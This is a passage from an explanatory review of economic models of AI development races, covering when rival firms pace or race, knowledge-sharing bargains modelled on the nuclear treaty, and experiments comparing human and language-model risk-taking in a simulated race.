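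Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on Markov-perfect equilibria and compare two strategies. In *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, what a firm does depends on its position:

- **Tied firms** go at full speed while they are below the safety threshold and at speed g when they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
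- **A follower** goes at full speed until it catches up.
- **A leader** does whatever is best for it given that the follower is racing. It may wait at once, race for a while before waiting, or race forever.

Profits have the same form as before, e^(αx − βy), with α greater than β. Suppose first that the hazard rate is λ at any distance above the threshold. Two tied firms at the threshold can race together, in which case their profits grow at rate α − β under a hazard rate of λ. If they pace together, their profits grow at the slower rate g(α − β) without any danger. The values are:

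- **Racing:** 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]
- **Pacing:** 1/[r − g(α − β)]

Pacing is at least as good if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together, so the condition again compares proportional gain with hazard.

If the danger increases with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value it actually has. If R is the value of racing per unit of initial profit, the effective hazard is 1/R − (r − α + β).

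A leader that slows down alone gives up more. Its own growth falls by (1 − g)α, and it gets nothing back because its rival does not slow down. When both firms slow down, each gets (1 − g)β back from its rival's slower progress. The two costs divide the races into three regions:

- **Effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both are equilibria.
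- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that always races.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the speed of safety research decides which region the firms are in:

| Safety speed (g) | Lower limit | Upper limit | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | racing |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | racing or pacing |
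| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | pacing |

Faster safety research favors pacing, but it may not be enough. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the firms' distance past the safety threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do, because they pull ahead of the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

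Firms that are already above the threshold may refuse to pause. With r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, tied firms in this position pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If the pause had to be longer, they would lose too much growth while still exposed to the danger, so they race forever. Pacing therefore works best for firms that start it before they pass the threshold.

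### Why the follower keeps racing

A follower has two reasons to hurry. Catching up earns it more without adding danger, and if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for a tie and might decide to race ahead.

The leader's choice depends on what it expects after the tie. In an example from the paper, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other values are as above, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, at level 0.2, and the follower is at 0.1. If the leader moves at speed g, the follower catches up at level 0.3, after 0.2 units of time. The leader's value per unit of its initial profit is:

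| | Follower paces after the tie | Follower keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps to speed g until the tie** | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| **Leader races forever** | 0.345 | 0.345 |

The 0.370 is calculated from the paper's formulas, and the other values appear in the paper. The leader gives up its lead for permanent safety if the follower will pace once it is level, but for only a short period of safety if the follower will keep racing.

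A leader already above the threshold may keep racing a little longer before it waits. When the hazard rate rises gradually with distance above the threshold, a short race just above it adds little danger, and the leader earns more while waiting at a higher level.

In the three-level model, rivals who remembered past moves could sustain an agreement to wait by threatening reckless deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can similarly agree to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. But this threat does not lower the level of danger at which permanent pacing becomes possible. A firm at the threshold can always get the value of racing by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it keep an agreement that is worth less.

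Memory can also allow arrangements that the firms prefer to pacing. Under some conditions, both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying at the safety threshold.

### Progress hidden inside firms

A firm may not know how fast its rival is developing until the rival deploys something. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival.

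Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices after L units of time and starts racing too, but needs another L to deploy the result. By then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L in deployed capability, which it keeps until disaster occurs. A longer lag increases this lead and makes cheating more tempting.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot be sustained, however short the lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained at any lag, because racing would not be worthwhile even if the rival never responded. Between these limits, pacing can be sustained only up to a maximum lag, provided the hazard rate always stays below (1 − g)α. The values below come from solving the paper's equation with a constant hazard rate, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

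| Hazard rate | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any |

At a hazard rate of 0.6, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small secret lead makes cheating worthwhile. At 0.9, the lead would have to be more than 0.30.

In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain, so firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. In *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter lag could do harm by reducing what a firm lost by waiting for proof that a doubtful rival had stopped. Here, neither firm doubts that the other is rational, and a firm that paces does not need to outlast its rival.

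### How this differs from a risky final level

In *Racing to Ruin*, development itself creates the danger, whether or not the firms deploy what they have built. Nobody wins the race, and the hazard continues as long as a firm keeps developing, so a race that never stops ends in disaster. The firms can end the danger completely by stopping. At a risky final level, by contrast, each attempt to win carries a fixed risk, and a victory can end the race before a disaster does. Racers at that level can remove the danger completely only if they never deploy.

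The ability to end the danger is what holds the firms back. In an appendix to *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard rate instead stays at its last value after both firms have stopped. A firm's profits are then worth π/(r + λ) when it stops, rather than π/r. Further development raises π but also raises λ, so the condition for continuing becomes

k > λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rate rises. Only the additional danger now counts against continuing, because stopping does nothing about the danger that already exists. If the hazard rate is constant, λ′ is zero, and a firm has no reason to stop at all.

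In the market-share example, λ′ is 0.4λ, so the right side is always below 0.4. The gain for tied firms is still 0.8, so the ceiling of 3.47 disappears. Restraint loses its appeal because it no longer brings safety, as in an endless stalemate at a risky final level when waiting is slightly dangerous.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* lies between these two cases. The firms' existing technology stays dangerous during a pause only until safety catches up, so waiting makes a given capability safer, as in the three-level model. However, a firm can always move ahead of safety again.

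A racer in the three-level model gains safety from its own learning, so it can be safer than its rival at the same capability level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety comes from outside at a fixed speed, even during a pause, and protects both firms equally. If researchers could make rapid progress only by studying the newest systems, as Bostrom assumes, a pause well short of those systems might also slow the safety research that the firms were waiting for.

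Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's main models includes a reckless laggard, which caused most of the danger in some three-level races. Another appendix to *Racing to Ruin* lets the hazard rate rise with the number of firms still developing at the frontier. The frontier still cannot pass the ceiling for a single active firm, provided each firm immediately sees when another stops. But any firm that has fallen behind in this version has stopped for good, so it cannot take a dangerous shortcut to catch up.

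## How people and language models act when they fall behind

Several of the models predict that a racer who is behind will take more risks, at least while they can still win. Few researchers have tested this on real decision-makers. The most direct evidence comes from two 2026 studies of the same short game, one with people and one with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Older research on military technology races is about how much laggards spend rather than how much risk they accept.

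### A race for two pounds

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company racing a rival for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round:

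| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race had nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

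The formulas in the paper give these expected earnings over a nine-round race for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both stay Safe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. When the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries a 10% risk and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

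### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, publishing them before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often that person chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

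After seeing the early results, the experimenters added the group with a 10% maximum. People in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was significantly more in a simple comparison. However, this group played later than the others and was 69% South African, compared with 23% and 43% for the groups with 60% and 90% maximums. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowed for paired players' influence on each other.

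### Copying the rival

The other findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. Exploratory results are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because searching for many patterns will turn up some by chance.

People tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607, with a p-value of 0.002, meaning there would be a 0.2% chance of finding an effect at least this large if there were really none. For someone who chose Safe in the last round and would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival would raise that chance to about 65%.

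In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair to have its own tendency towards Unsafe, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs. But two people who copied each other would also end up with similar habits, so this regression may underestimate copying.

### The effect of being behind

The evidence on race position is less robust. In one full regression that includes each person's first-round choice, a one-step lead lowers Unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 43%. Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

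Both numbers apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The effect of a lead depends on a player's own last move, and this interaction is significant in both regressions. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation. A negative number means people chose Unsafe less often when ahead and more often when behind.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | With first-round choice | Without it |
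|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

People who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, mainly when the rival had also chosen Safe. In the estimates for people who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression, with one average effect for all four combinations of the players' previous choices, gives a small positive coefficient that is not significant at the 5% level. The paper's title is therefore a stronger claim than its regressions support.

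Players' habits could still partly hide a real effect of falling behind. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so people who like choosing it tend to be ahead, and they will probably choose it again. The first-round choice roughly measures this habit, and the estimated effect of position becomes stronger when the regression includes it.

### When a losing player risks nothing

The rules also make it hard to tell why someone who was behind chose Unsafe. A player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback, no matter how many risks they took. Anyone sure of losing should therefore choose Unsafe every time, because it earns more points in each round. Some people may have chosen it for those points rather than to catch up.

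The loser can even expect more points than the winner. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe and the other chooses it from the second round on, staying half a step behind. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, the leader can expect 12 points after allowing for the setback, while the loser keeps 17.

A laggard in the three-level model faces a very different choice from one in the experiment, because deploying may cause a disaster that is worse for it than losing. The experiment has no shared disaster, so players didn't have to consider harm to a rival and had no reason to win in order to stop a reckless one.

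Players also could not choose when to deploy. A Safe move still brought them closer to the end of the race, and the technology did not become safer as they learned more. The experiment therefore tests how people trade speed against a private risk, but not whether they would wait for a safer version. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment has no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone.

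Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. When players strongly favor higher-earning strategies, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%. People in the experiment showed no such drop. The model fits their behavior best when players barely respond to earnings. In that best fit, a player comparing two strategies that differ by 50 points, half the prize, adopts the higher-earning one only 62% of the time.

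### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). The models were two of OpenAI's small "nano" models, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each played against a copy of itself. The main comparison is between 420 records from the models, 60 for each, and 340 from the human experiment. Each record contains one player's moves through a race.

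Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices, leaving out the first round for humans. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

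| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

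People varied much more than the copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar records and found eleven common patterns of play. The people showed all eleven, but every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. So a model whose average is close to the human average can still be a poor stand-in for a group of people.

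### Whether the models respond to their position

To see what drove the choices, Pham and colleagues trained one statistical predictor for each language model and one for the people, then measured how much each piece of information contributed to each one's predictions. In the last column, 0.50 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

| | Rival's last move | Gap in the race | Maximum risk | Accuracy |
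|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 14% | 12% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4% | 44% | 16% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 33% | 22% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 23% | 35% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7% | 13% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 27% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 4% | 14% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 0% | 30% | 1.00 |

The gap seems to matter most for GPT-5-nano, but the predictor of its choices did no better than guessing, so the 44% means little. The predictor for people was only slightly better. The risk level alone explains Claude Opus 5's choices. Its rival's last move was usually the same as its own because both copies followed the same rule, which may make it look as if it copied its rival. When two copies always make the same choice, neither gets ahead, so such races offer almost no evidence about falling behind.

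Races with three to five players allow a more direct comparison, but only for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was alone in last place. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% and 87% of the time in the same positions.

The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as strongly risk-seeking. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 63% of the time when it was in the lead and 50% when it was in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that the players that chose Unsafe most often had moved into the lead by doing so, a problem that also affects the human data.

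These instructions had a far larger effect than position. Describing the executive in the most risk-seeking terms rather than the most cautious raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer who used language models to simulate a race could therefore get almost any level of recklessness by rewording the instructions.

### Whether the models understood the game

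People had to pass a comprehension test before they could play. Pham and colleagues ran detailed comprehension checks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17% of the time.

Its choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. It never chose Unsafe when they described a technology race, but chose it up to about a third of the time when they used a different story with the same rules. The larger models may understand the game better, but the checks on Qwen do not show whether they do. Until researchers check this, a model's Unsafe choices are weak evidence that it was deliberately gambling to catch up.

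### Spending on military research

States in a race also choose how much to spend on research, which became a major part of military competition during the Cold War. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) reports that research took up less than 1% of the major powers' military spending before the Second World War and 11–13% afterwards. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80% of its spending on military research. From 1981 to 1987, the American defence budget grew by 38% in real terms, while its research spending doubled.

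In *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, Koubi (1998) examined how a country's position in a race to develop a new weapon affects its research effort. The leader outspends the laggard, and both tend to try harder when the laggard catches up, which fits Harris and Vickers's result for competitors in general.

Research spending does not show how reckless a laggard is, because a state can spend more on research without deploying anything sooner. In Stafford and colleagues' three-level model, racers cannot choose how much to spend on research, and all of them learn at the same fixed rate. A laggard that could buy faster progress would have a better chance of catching up without a dangerous gamble, but catching up can also give a laggard that was holding back a reason to deploy.

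## Ways to make waiting pay

A racer waits when waiting would harm it less than taking a risk. The harm from waiting depends on how likely defeat is and how bad it would be, so most proposals for safer races try to change one or the other.

### Making defeat less harmful

Enmity, e, is a natural target because, in the model of Stafford and colleagues, lowering it either reduces the minimum overall disaster risk or leaves it unchanged.

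In the earlier example with slow progress, a fall in enmity from 0.9 to 0.7 removes most of the risk, because the laggard stops gambling. A further fall to 0.2 has almost no effect.

Stafford and colleagues suggest building institutions that help rivals trust each other. They also describe enmity as how desperate a racer is to win, so a state with other ways to protect itself should have lower enmity. For example, Stafford and Trager expect small states under a major power's nuclear umbrella to accept risks that the major power would not accept in giving up a technology.

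A promise to share the prize would also lower enmity. Suppose that e = 0.9 and the winner gives 0.15 of its payoff to the loser. The winner then loses 0.15, the loser loses 0.75, and a disaster is still a loss of 1. On the usual scale, where the winner loses 0 and a disaster is a loss of 1, enmity becomes (0.75 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 0.71. That is low enough to stop the laggard in the example from gambling, but only if the laggard trusts the winner to keep the promise after the race, when nothing forces the winner to.

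### Helping the laggard or the leader

When a capable laggard is ready to gamble, outsiders can reduce the risk either by helping it catch up, so that it can compete using a safer version, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues imagine a race in autonomous weapons between the United States and China, in which whichever country is behind is willing to deploy its best weapon before it understands the risks. Other countries might make the world safer by helping either side.

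Helping the laggard can backfire if the laggard was holding back, as in the earlier example with e = 0.3 and δ0 = 22%. A little help may also be worse than none. In the slow-progress example with e = 0.9, the laggard waits if each attempt has a 1% chance of winning but gambles if the chance is 3%, so a little help could raise the risk from 7% to 41%.

Hindering the laggard has mixed effects too. In 2022 the United States tightened its limits on exports of computer chips to China, partly to keep the Chinese military from using them in new weapons. Take the slow-progress example again, but let knowledge advance faster (α = 0.25), and suppose that such controls stop the laggard from learning anything more. Solving the model gives these overall risks:

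| Enmity | Laggard keeps learning | Laggard stops learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2.9% | 25% |

At e = 0.7, the laggard won't risk deploying even if it has no hope of catching up. The leader no longer has to fear a tie, so it waits for the safe final level. At e = 0.85, the laggard holds back only while it can hope to catch up. Without that hope it deploys, and so does the leader.

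Outsiders would therefore need to know how hostile the rivals are and how well the laggard's technology works, but they can only guess at both. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning their results into a general rule about gaps. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. They see their results as mainly useful for identifying dangerous moments in a race.

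### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager propose a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In their model, two states accumulate units of basic AI knowledge. Each period, both states decide whether to do research, which costs 1 and may produce a discovery. Any discovery that advances the frontier may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge it requires. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states but, unlike a disaster in the three-level model, does not end the race. At the end of each period, the state with more knowledge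 can share as much of its lead as it likes.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. It stops sharing when it discovers transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share as agreed, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently.

The leader can give the laggard knowledge it has already tested, and in return the laggard stops experimenting. The leader is then sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The threat of a new race enforces the bargain, and that threat stays believable because the shared knowledge keeps the laggard from ever falling further behind.

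### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Free knowledge may not persuade a laggard to give up if it is close behind, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call the need for a gap between these extremes the "Goldilocks effect". In their main example, the bargain works only when the gap is two units, because the laggard would rather race at a gap of one and the leader would rather not share at three or more.

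The values in that example show why the leader refuses to share when the gap is large. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and its accidents reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. A state earns 0.9 per period from a unit of knowledge that only it has, or 0.45 if both states have it. States value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now, so earning 0.45 every period, starting with the next, is worth about 8.6 today.

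A laggard would therefore do research even if it could never win the race. One period of research lowers its expected payoff by 1.25, including its share of the accidents, but gives it a 40% chance of gaining 8.6, which is worth about 3.4.

The leader gains 8.6 by refusing to share one unit. Suppose its refusal starts a race it cannot lose. Over the rest of the race, the leader would lose about 2.7 from the laggard's accidents. It would lose about another 3.7 because the laggard would learn a little faster on its own than under the bargain, which gives the laggard nothing for the final discovery. These losses total about 6.4, which is less than the gain, so the leader refuses to share.

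Only the danger of losing the race can persuade the leader to accept the bargain. Winning is worth 5 more than losing in every later period, so a moderate chance of defeat is enough. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard accepts the bargain and the leader refuses it, whatever the gap between them.

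A large gap can prevent a race when ordinary knowledge is less valuable. With the example's other values unchanged, a distant laggard stops doing research without any bargain if a unit of ordinary knowledge earns less than about 0.33 per period. Between 0.33 and 0.50, the laggard would continue, but the leader is willing to share at any distance just to avoid the accidents. If ordinary knowledge is valuable enough, no bargain is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

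### Why payments can fail

The leader could offer money instead of knowledge. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue racing.

Regular payments from the leader to the laggard can fail to prevent a race, because the gap between them grows while only the leader does research. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the bargain fails from the start.

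Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, sharing works where payments fail. If discoveries come slowly, the payments may last so long that the laggard accepts them even though it knows they will end. In some cases only payments work. A growing gap also helps by making the laggard less likely to rejoin the race if something unexpected happens.

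### How much each side needs to see

The bargain can survive even if one side cannot monitor the other. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share its knowledge. The laggard does not gain by cheating if transformative AI is probably far away or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because it would be paying for research when it could get knowledge from the leader for free.

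In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one unit at fixed intervals. If the leader is unlucky and discovers nothing for long enough, its lead disappears and it has nothing to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the bargain collapses. Stafford and Trager's calculations suggest that the arrangement can still work if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and each is unlikely to be transformative AI.

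In each version, only one side is unable to monitor the other. Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

### The nuclear bargain

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading to states that did not have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. In 1958, American intelligence had judged that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade.

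The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967. The final version, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968, promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The objectors were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to accept help with nuclear power instead.

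It is less clear how much the bargain reduced the spread of weapons. Peaceful nuclear technology can help a state build a bomb, and Stafford and Trager cite studies that found states receiving it were more likely to pursue one. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still debate whether the bargain has done more harm than good.

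Such a bargain restrains the laggard but not the leader. For the most dangerous technologies, Stafford and Trager think a total ban on some research may be better for humanity.

### Pausing from behind

A laggard might also stop without getting anything in return. The 2025 forum post *Pause from behind losing heroically* makes this case for a race to superintelligence. A laggard that is certain to lose might as well give the leader time to win safely. The argument requires four things to be true of the laggard:

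1. It cannot catch up while both sides continue at their current speeds.
2. The leader will not slow down so much out of caution that the laggard could overtake it.
3. It would rather lose than suffer a disaster, which means that e is below 1.
4. The winner takes everything, so there is no reward for coming second.

The laggard then loses nothing by stopping, so it has reason to stop even if it doesn't believe that the danger is large or that the leader will respond. If there is a 20% chance that the leader pauses too, and the leader's pause would cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, the laggard reduces the risk by 2 points by stopping.

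The leader can respond with a pause of its own if three more conditions hold:

1. It knows that the laggard has stopped and would notice if it started again.
2. It would stay ahead if both started again together.
3. No breakthrough during the pause could let the laggard overtake it.

The leader can then pause without endangering its victory, for as long as it thinks the extra safety is worth the delay. The need to notice a restart resembles the need for fast detection in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

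The argument is much weaker if the laggard might still win. Let r be the risk of disaster if both race, and p the laggard's chance of winning if there is no disaster. Let a be the chance that the leader responds to a pause, and x the resulting fall in risk. Suppose that stopping changes the risk only through the leader's response. The laggard's expected loss is r + (1 − r)(1 − p)e if it races and (r − ax) + (1 − r + ax)e if it stops. Stopping is better if

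p < ax(1 − e) / [(1 − r)e]

With r = 20%, a = 50% and x = 10 percentage points, a laggard with e = 0.5 should stop if its chance of winning is below about 6%. At e = 0.9, the limit is only 0.7%, so a bitter enemy may keep racing even when it is almost certain to lose.

In the three-level model, a laggard can also win without catching up, by deploying a dangerous version now. At e = 0.9 in the slow-progress example, it wins about one race in ten this way.

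Even a laggard that is not deploying may be worse off if it gives up research. In the table on hindering the laggard, a laggard at e = 0.7 that keeps learning has a 15% chance of winning. If it stopped learning for good, the leader would wait for the safe final level, and the risk of disaster would fall from 2.9% to zero. But the laggard's expected loss would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, so it has no reason to stop.

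The post recommends the strategy only for desperate situations that already meet most of the conditions. A leader could race harder to make the laggard's position hopeless, but that would make the world more dangerous if the laggard did not stop. If there were several laggards, all of them would have to pause. According to a critical note above the post, AI progress may be too uneven for this scenario, and a short pause would probably not be nearly enough to make superintelligence safe.

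### What a cautious leader can do with its lead

A leader that has gained time must still decide how to use it. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) compares the race to one through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers. He calls weighing the risk of moving too fast against the risk of moving too slowly the "deployment problem".

In the three-level model, the danger ends when the leader wins. In Karnofsky's scenario, others may still build dangerous systems after the leader has deployed a safe one, so the leader has to reduce the danger from its rivals as well as from its own system.

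A developer that waits can use the time to look for evidence of danger and show it to rivals, who may be underestimating the risk of deploying. Companies could also merge or agree to share safety research so that they don't have to hurry. Karnofsky also wants the leader to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the system. In the three-level model, theft could turn a harmless laggard into a capable and reckless competitor.

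Karnofsky thinks that once the leader is confident its system is safe, it should urgently deploy the system to defend against less careful developers. The system could, for example, find and fix security holes before a dangerous AI exploited them. This would reduce a laggard's chance of success, which might deter it from gambling. The plan backfires if the leader is wrong about its own system, and Karnofsky warns that developers will easily convince themselves that their own systems are safer than others'.

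*Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives a more detailed scenario. An imaginary company, Magma, expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and is six months to two years ahead of everyone else. At first it concentrates on safety, security and deals with other companies, while an international agency monitors dangerous projects. Once Magma has a powerful system it trusts, it can use that system to help contain the others.

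If this is not enough, Karnofsky thinks governments might have to stop dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks or the threat of military force. He also thinks Magma might deploy a system that could itself cause a catastrophe if others were about to deploy something worse, but only as a last resort.

Agreements to slow down work best if the racers already want to slow down. Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky in July 2025, says Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them wish to slow down but feel forced to race. A developer that would hurry even without rivals will not slow down just because its rivals do. It would first have to change its mind about the danger or about how much it gains by deploying soon.

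### If the final level is risky

When the final level is safe, a leader that no longer fears its rival can wait to deploy until it reaches that level. When the final level is risky, extra time reduces the danger only if the racers use what they learn to deploy more safely or agree not to deploy.

Removing a rival can still help, because a leader without competition can settle for a weaker version. In the earlier example of two racers at a risky level 3, the overall risk would fall from 18.75% if both deployed fully to 5% if a lone leader used the weakest version. A knowledge-sharing bargain or a pause by the racer who is behind could therefore make the race safer, but not if the leader waited and then deployed fully anyway.

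Lowering enmity also works at a risky final level, because less hostile racers can both hold back to partial deployment.

Helping the leader get further ahead becomes less reliable, because reaching level 3 no longer ends the race. In the earlier example with a large gap, helping the laggard reach level 2 instead would make the race much safer at e = 0.9, but more dangerous at e = 0.7.

The racers can avoid the risk entirely only if they accept a permanent stalemate, and whether they would accept one depends on its cost, q. A bargain like the nuclear treaty might reduce q by giving both sides the peaceful benefits of related research. However, the leader would also have to give up the dangerous technology, whereas in Stafford and Trager's bargain the leader continues development until it has transformative AI.
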